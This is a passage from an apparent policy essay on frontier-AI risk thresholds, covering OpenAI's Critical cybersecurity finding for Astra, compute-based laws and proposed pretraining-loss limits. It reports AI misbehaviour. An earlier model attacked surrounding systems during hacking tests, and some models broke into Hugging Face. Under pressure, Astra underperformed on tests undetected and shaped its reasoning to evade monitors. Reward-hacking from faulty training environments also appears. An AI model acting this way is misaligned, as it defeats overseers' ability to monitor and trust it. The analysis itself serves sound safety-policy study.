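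| Condition for release | Risk no higher than Medium once safeguards are in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The new wording made Critical easier to reach. Hardly any model could be shown to break all software, whereas experts can test a model on a sample of important systems, so the change probably brought a declaration forward. The condition for release became looser, changing from a stated level of remaining risk to a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also dropped a weapons clause from the 2023 text, under which a model that enabled anyone at all to create a known biological threat would have been Critical. The 2025 text reserves that level for new threats and for models that can carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment.

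| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra |
| 7 August | Announced this, paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring |
| 18 August | Said that it had slowed development and would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra met the Critical threshold |
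| 3 September | Released Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations |

The evidence for the cybersecurity finding was much more direct than the evidence in biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

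Experts can find out in days whether a program can break into a test computer, but biology has no equivalent test that is both quick and safe. That difference probably explains why OpenAI needed only 26 days to go from suspicion to a finding about Astra, while Anthropic still hadn't settled its question about biology nine months after activating ASL-3.

OpenAI began adding safeguards before the finding. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 7 August it monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. Staff had to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. Before that summer, OpenAI had not monitored all training and testing in which models used tools, so Astra may have had dangerous abilities for a while before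 the stricter rules applied, though nobody outside the company can say how long.

OpenAI had another reason for caution besides the threshold. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks because of this incident, and it might have tightened its rules even if Astra had been weaker.

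The order of events also suited OpenAI, because it never had to announce a Critical model that it could not yet release. Its framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had made its suspicion public within a day and had paused some of the work, which is most of what an earlier declaration would have achieved, although a critic could say that the company declared the threshold reached only once doing so had few consequences for it.

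OpenAI restricted Astra's release. Axios reports that paying ChatGPT customers had to wait a few days longer than the first organisations. OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access to defenders later. In a test that used jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, and classifiers check what gets past the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI admits that these limits will prevent some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

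OpenAI also tested what Astra might do without a malicious user. It gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI saw this only under such pressure, but the ability makes monitoring less dependable as a second line of defence.

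The rules for the Critical level were also unfinished. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It judged Astra by the 2025 threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that on 28 September, almost four weeks after the finding, the company was still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs.

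### How precise the thresholds are

Both companies acted under rules that outside reviewers consider vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best-scoring framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

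Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Aviation and nuclear regulators can ask how likely an accident is and how many people it would harm, but the AI frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Under many of the frameworks, the company only "may consider" a step as serious as a pause. Jackson and colleagues likewise find that cybersecurity thresholds are weakly linked to evidence and seldom based on a specific account of how an attack would happen.

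*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives an example of an imprecise threshold. The High threshold for biology refers to helping novices create a threat, but it doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. In the laboratory trial, about 5 per cent of the people with AI completed the core tasks, which could be far above or far below the threshold.

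Stelling and colleagues graded companies on what they had written rather than what they did, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's precaution in 2025 shows that a company with a low score can still act early. But outsiders cannot hold a company to an imprecise rule, so they had to rely on Anthropic and OpenAI choosing to be careful. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of its step as "precautionary and provisional". A company that takes such a step by choice may also reverse it.

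### Compared with what?

A threshold based on how much a model helps novices needs a baseline, because novices can already learn a good deal from textbooks and websites. The choice of baseline can matter more than the wording of the threshold. Suppose that 2 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and that a company will act if its model raises this by at least 3 percentage points. Novices using its next three models succeed 4, 6 and 8 per cent of the time. If the baseline is 2021, the company acts on the second model, which adds 4 points. If each model is instead compared with the one before it, every increase is only 2 points, and the company never acts even though the success rate has quadrupled.

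This is the closest thing in safety policy to the AI effect. People stop counting a machine's help once it has become ordinary. The wording of the threshold stays the same while the point of comparison rises, so this can happen without anyone changing their mind about what is dangerous.

OpenAI and Anthropic partly guarded against a rising baseline by fixing a year. OpenAI compares help with biology to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, in its safeguards report, counts the harm AI adds to a world with only the tools of 2023. The later date protects less because people already had capable chatbots in 2023. Amazon's threshold refers to help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", which would let the baseline rise with each new public model. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity needs no baseline because it concerns what a model can do by itself.

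The baseline can still rise when a company chooses its safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI argues that such a release raises the risk for everyone and reduces how much of that risk its own safeguards can prevent. A person who wants help with an attack would use the other model, while OpenAI's customers would face restrictions that protect nobody. OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

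Stelling and colleagues object that if several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they could all weaken their standards together. OpenAI's last condition makes an endless decline less likely, since a company can't cite a more careful rival to justify weakening its own standards. But every company could still lower its standards almost to those of the least careful one. Lowering standards in response to a rival's model is easiest to defend when that model is already as capable and as easy to use, though the framework doesn't require OpenAI to confirm either. It is harder to defend when the rival's model is somewhat worse or harder to obtain, because restrictions on the better model still prevent some harm.

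Even a fixed baseline gets harder to measure. Hong and colleagues had to block language models on the laptops and the network to approximate a group without AI, and four of its 76 members still reported occasionally using AI to study. As AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and education, researchers will find it harder to recruit novices who have learned nothing from it. They may have to compare new models with the recorded results of older trials, such as the 6.6 per cent completion rate for the core tasks among people using only the internet in 2025.

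## Limits based on training compute and pretraining loss

Lawmakers have mostly set limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of deciding how much help from a model is too much. Several laws impose duties on a developer once training compute passes a fixed threshold. Applying the threshold doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model understands anything or what a novice could do with it. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based instead on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage.

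### Rules that count operations

A company can estimate training compute before it starts. The usual rule of thumb is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is just above the line in the European Union's AI Act. The American rules set theirs ten times higher.

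| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
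| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | A public report at release and reports of serious incidents; larger developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The rules also differ in what they count. The European total covers all computing meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification, but its definition doesn't mention artificial data. New York amended its act in 2026 to follow California's closely. The revoked federal order referred only to computing power used in training, without listing the stages. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on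 training a model and 4 × 10^25 on producing artificial data for it. The European method gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which would exceed the American threshold, but a literal reading of California's definition gives 8 × 10^25, which is below it.

The rules differ more importantly in what officials can do about a model below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on criteria such as test results and the number of users. It can also change the threshold without a full revision of the law, and a company can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. The federal order let the Secretary of Commerce redefine which models companies had to report. California and New York gave officials no power to designate individual models. California's Department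 of Technology is to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass them.

### How a fixed line falls behind

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The time *t* it takes for the cost of an ability to fall to a tenth is then given by

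6^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

An ability that requires 10^26 operations today would therefore require 10^25 in 15 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same reduction would take about 25 months.

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 operations because, when the law takes effect, training a model with a worrying ability takes that much compute. A company's largest training run at that time uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and its runs grow threefold a year. Combined with the sixfold gain in efficiency, its effective compute grows 18-fold a year, so it reaches the ability after about 5 months. Its runs don't cross the threshold until about month 13. For about eight months, the law does not apply to the company's models even though they have the ability.

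Those eight months of delay arose because lawmakers did not update the standard as the meaning of its number changed. Neither redefinition nor uncertain measurement contributed, since the wording stayed the same and anyone could check the arithmetic.

A company whose training runs stopped growing would never cross the threshold, and this is now a realistic possibility. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even if it didn't limit its own pace. He still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much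 of it goes into experiments, which aren't covered by laws that count the operations used to train one model.

California's definition of a frontier model would therefore exclude most of the year's Claude models. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold must still publish a safety framework, but it must publish a report at release only for frontier models. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the gap has not obviously deprived the public of a safeguard, but a less forthcoming company could use it to avoid reporting.

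机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for the training compute threshold to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP for large developers. This is the reverse of the AI effect, since the company wants its own models to count at a lower threshold. But at a rate of sixfold a year, the change would only make up for the previous 15 months, and lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again in 2027.

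In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) sensibly conclude that exceeding a training compute threshold should be enough to bring a model under the rules, but staying below it should not be enough to exempt the model. The European law works roughly this way, provided that the Commission uses its power to designate models below the threshold.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would weaken because pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and companies were turning to models that reason at length when someone uses them. It was right that these laws would weaken, since they do not cover computing used to answer users, but OpenAI's figures for 2026 show that pretraining did not hit a wall.

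### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text held back from its training, after the first stage.

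In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the start of the sentence, records the probability it assigns to the actual next word, and repeats this for each later word. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The results below use invented probabilities for two models.

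| Word to predict | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "really", after "I" | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "like", after "I really" | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "chocolate", after "I really like" | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Loss | 2.07 | 1.54 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 4.6 |

On average, Model B is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 4.6 equally likely words, and Model A is about as uncertain as someone choosing among nearly eight. Both numbers depend only on how much the model expected "chocolate", not on whether it is a good thing to say.

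A limit on pretraining loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because it still applies when researchers find a way to reach the same loss with fewer operations. It would therefore have covered the efficient Claude models that were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own systems. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI had not released.

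Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, on the forum LessWrong). Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and says he doesn't know what they will be.

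That range may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The unreleased model's loss is 0.032 above the top of Pachocki's range. OpenAI would close that gap in about two and a half months at the recent rate, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old one. The recent rate is based on less than a year of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

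Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. In September, Pachocki had given three reasons in *An Alien Mind* (2026) why OpenAI could rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, which creates an incentive to make the reasoning look good. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining makes them much more capable even when they don't write any reasoning down.

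This last reason connects loss to safety more directly than its critics usually allow. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can consistently do more without written reasoning. If so, falling loss weakens our ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning, and a limit on loss would keep that safeguard from weakening further until someone had built a replacement.

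The proposal is only a sketch. Pachocki named no first limit, and Davidmanheim reports that several OpenAI employees quickly said the company was not making a specific proposal. The milestone for continuing past a limit would also need a clear definition. Although a company could not dispute that it had reached a limit once its loss was below 0.70, it could dispute whether a new monitoring method was good enough for it to continue.

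On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a broader statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles in his commentary. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about "evolving", because a limit doesn't restrain developers if they can move it whenever they approach it. The second principle would prevent that only if somebody other than the developer judged the safeguards.

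### One number for two companies

Loss is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 150. If one company divides the page into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 1.15 and 0.88. Under an agreement to keep loss per token at or above 1.00, the company using 170 tokens would have to stop and the one using 130 could continue, although neither model is better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI's employees replied that such adjustments were not hard.

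Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Anthropic measured loss on its own code, so only the trends, not the values, can be compared between its results (0.22 to 0.31) and OpenAI's (0.73 to 0.99). A single limit for all developers would require a shared text that none of them had seen, perhaps held by an outside evaluator who ran every model on it.

### Kaplan's three objections

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its figures or explain what was wrong with the metric. Four days later, Kaplan (2026) did both in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and accepts that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he objects to using loss as the basis for a limit.

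His strongest objection is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR used in its study of the company. 机器之心 gives both sets of figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
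| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have nearly the same loss, yet the last scores more than ten points above the first. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. These examples date from 2024 and early 2025, when companies were getting large gains from reasoning. In 2026 loss and capability both improved, but at different rates. 机器之心 cites METR's observation that OpenAI's capability scores had accelerated much less than its loss.

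Kaplan also expects companies to game the loss figure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people are held to it. Companies normally want good scores, but under a limit they would want a bad one. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test drift away from that of the training data. Each would make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so companies would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower a general capability score, by contrast, a company would have to make its product worse or lie.

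Davidmanheim replies to a similar complaint on LessWrong that loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives, though a company could easily sabotage it on purpose. Deception by the model is also less of a worry with loss, because loss is measured before a model has learned to pursue difficult goals. A capability score measured after all training can be distorted by the model as well as by the company. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

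The last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make development more dangerous, because companies would take smaller pretrained models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing what people want. Kaplan links faulty environments to some recent incidents. He also published results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training at the same time. Lower scores in this audit mean less misaligned behaviour.

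| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger pretrained models behaved better. But the comparison covers four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that it is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior. If so, the table would be evidence for Pachocki's worry instead of Kaplan's.

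Kaplan concedes that stronger pretrained models can hide more of their thinking, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning better than earlier models did. He answers that the models companies use as monitors also improve. That answer is plausible where a monitor can see what a model does, but better monitors help less when the model has done the important thinking without writing it down.

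Any limit on finished models also lets companies spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Once the limit rose, they could move much faster than before. Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection in the comments on Davidmanheim's post and would rather cap the computing power companies may use, or make them wait before deploying new models.

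### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things, which 机器之心 lists as general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of that work still involves people. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators.

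That last condition matters because the most capable models are unreleased. Anthropic's best internal model in November had a capability score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. A measure triggered only at release would come too late for a model already being used to help build its successor. Kaplan connects his measures to a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a cooling-off period in which a company would wait some days after training such a model before using it for research on making AI more capable.

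Kaplan's four measures are harder to game than loss alone, and they cover the risks people worry about. But they bring back the difficulties that a single number was meant to avoid. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and could not determine whether AI had doubled the company's pace. Somebody also has to decide what to do when the measures conflict, and Kaplan has not published a value for any of them that would require a company to stop.

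Both companies slowed down without waiting for an agreed measure. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment in the meantime. Unless Anthropic also limits reinforcement learning, the delay is open to Kaplan's own objection that the effort may go there instead.

### Numbers and descriptions

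A count of operations is hard to reinterpret. A company that has used 3 × 10^26 operations can't argue that it is below a threshold of 10^26, whereas Anthropic could reasonably debate what it means to "fully" automate a junior researcher's job. The AI effect doesn't weaken a compute threshold, because the threshold applies whether or not anyone is impressed by the model. People can still dispute the method of counting, but lawmakers can settle most of that in advance.

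The drawback of these limits is that they measure ability only indirectly. The link between 10^26 operations and any particular danger was loose in 2023 and has loosened every year since. Loss tracks pretraining more closely but misses the second stage of training, which the European and Californian counts of training compute at least include. These limits also don't indicate what protection is needed. A company that finds its model can break into hardened systems knows to guard the model's files and restrict its users, while a company whose model has reached a loss of 0.70 knows only that a new ability may be about to appear.

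Descriptions of ability don't become outdated as training gets more efficient. The ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected software will be as dangerous in 2030 as it is now, even if training a model to do it takes much less compute. But someone has to test for the ability, and the tests saturate or give mixed results when the answer starts to matter.

A law could lower its compute threshold sixfold each year. A threshold of 10^26 in January 2026 would be about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that. If the sixfold estimate were right, this would remove the delay in the earlier example without a new vote. It would also soon cover small developers whose models could do only what everyone else's had done for years, though a minimum revenue like the $500 million that California requires of a "large" developer could exempt most of them.

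The European combination seems better than either kind of trigger alone. The presumption takes effect automatically, so a company can't delay its duties by disputing what its model can do. Designation can then cover efficient models that fall below the compute threshold, but officials must first notice such a model and argue that it is dangerous, which brings back the disputes about ability for those models.
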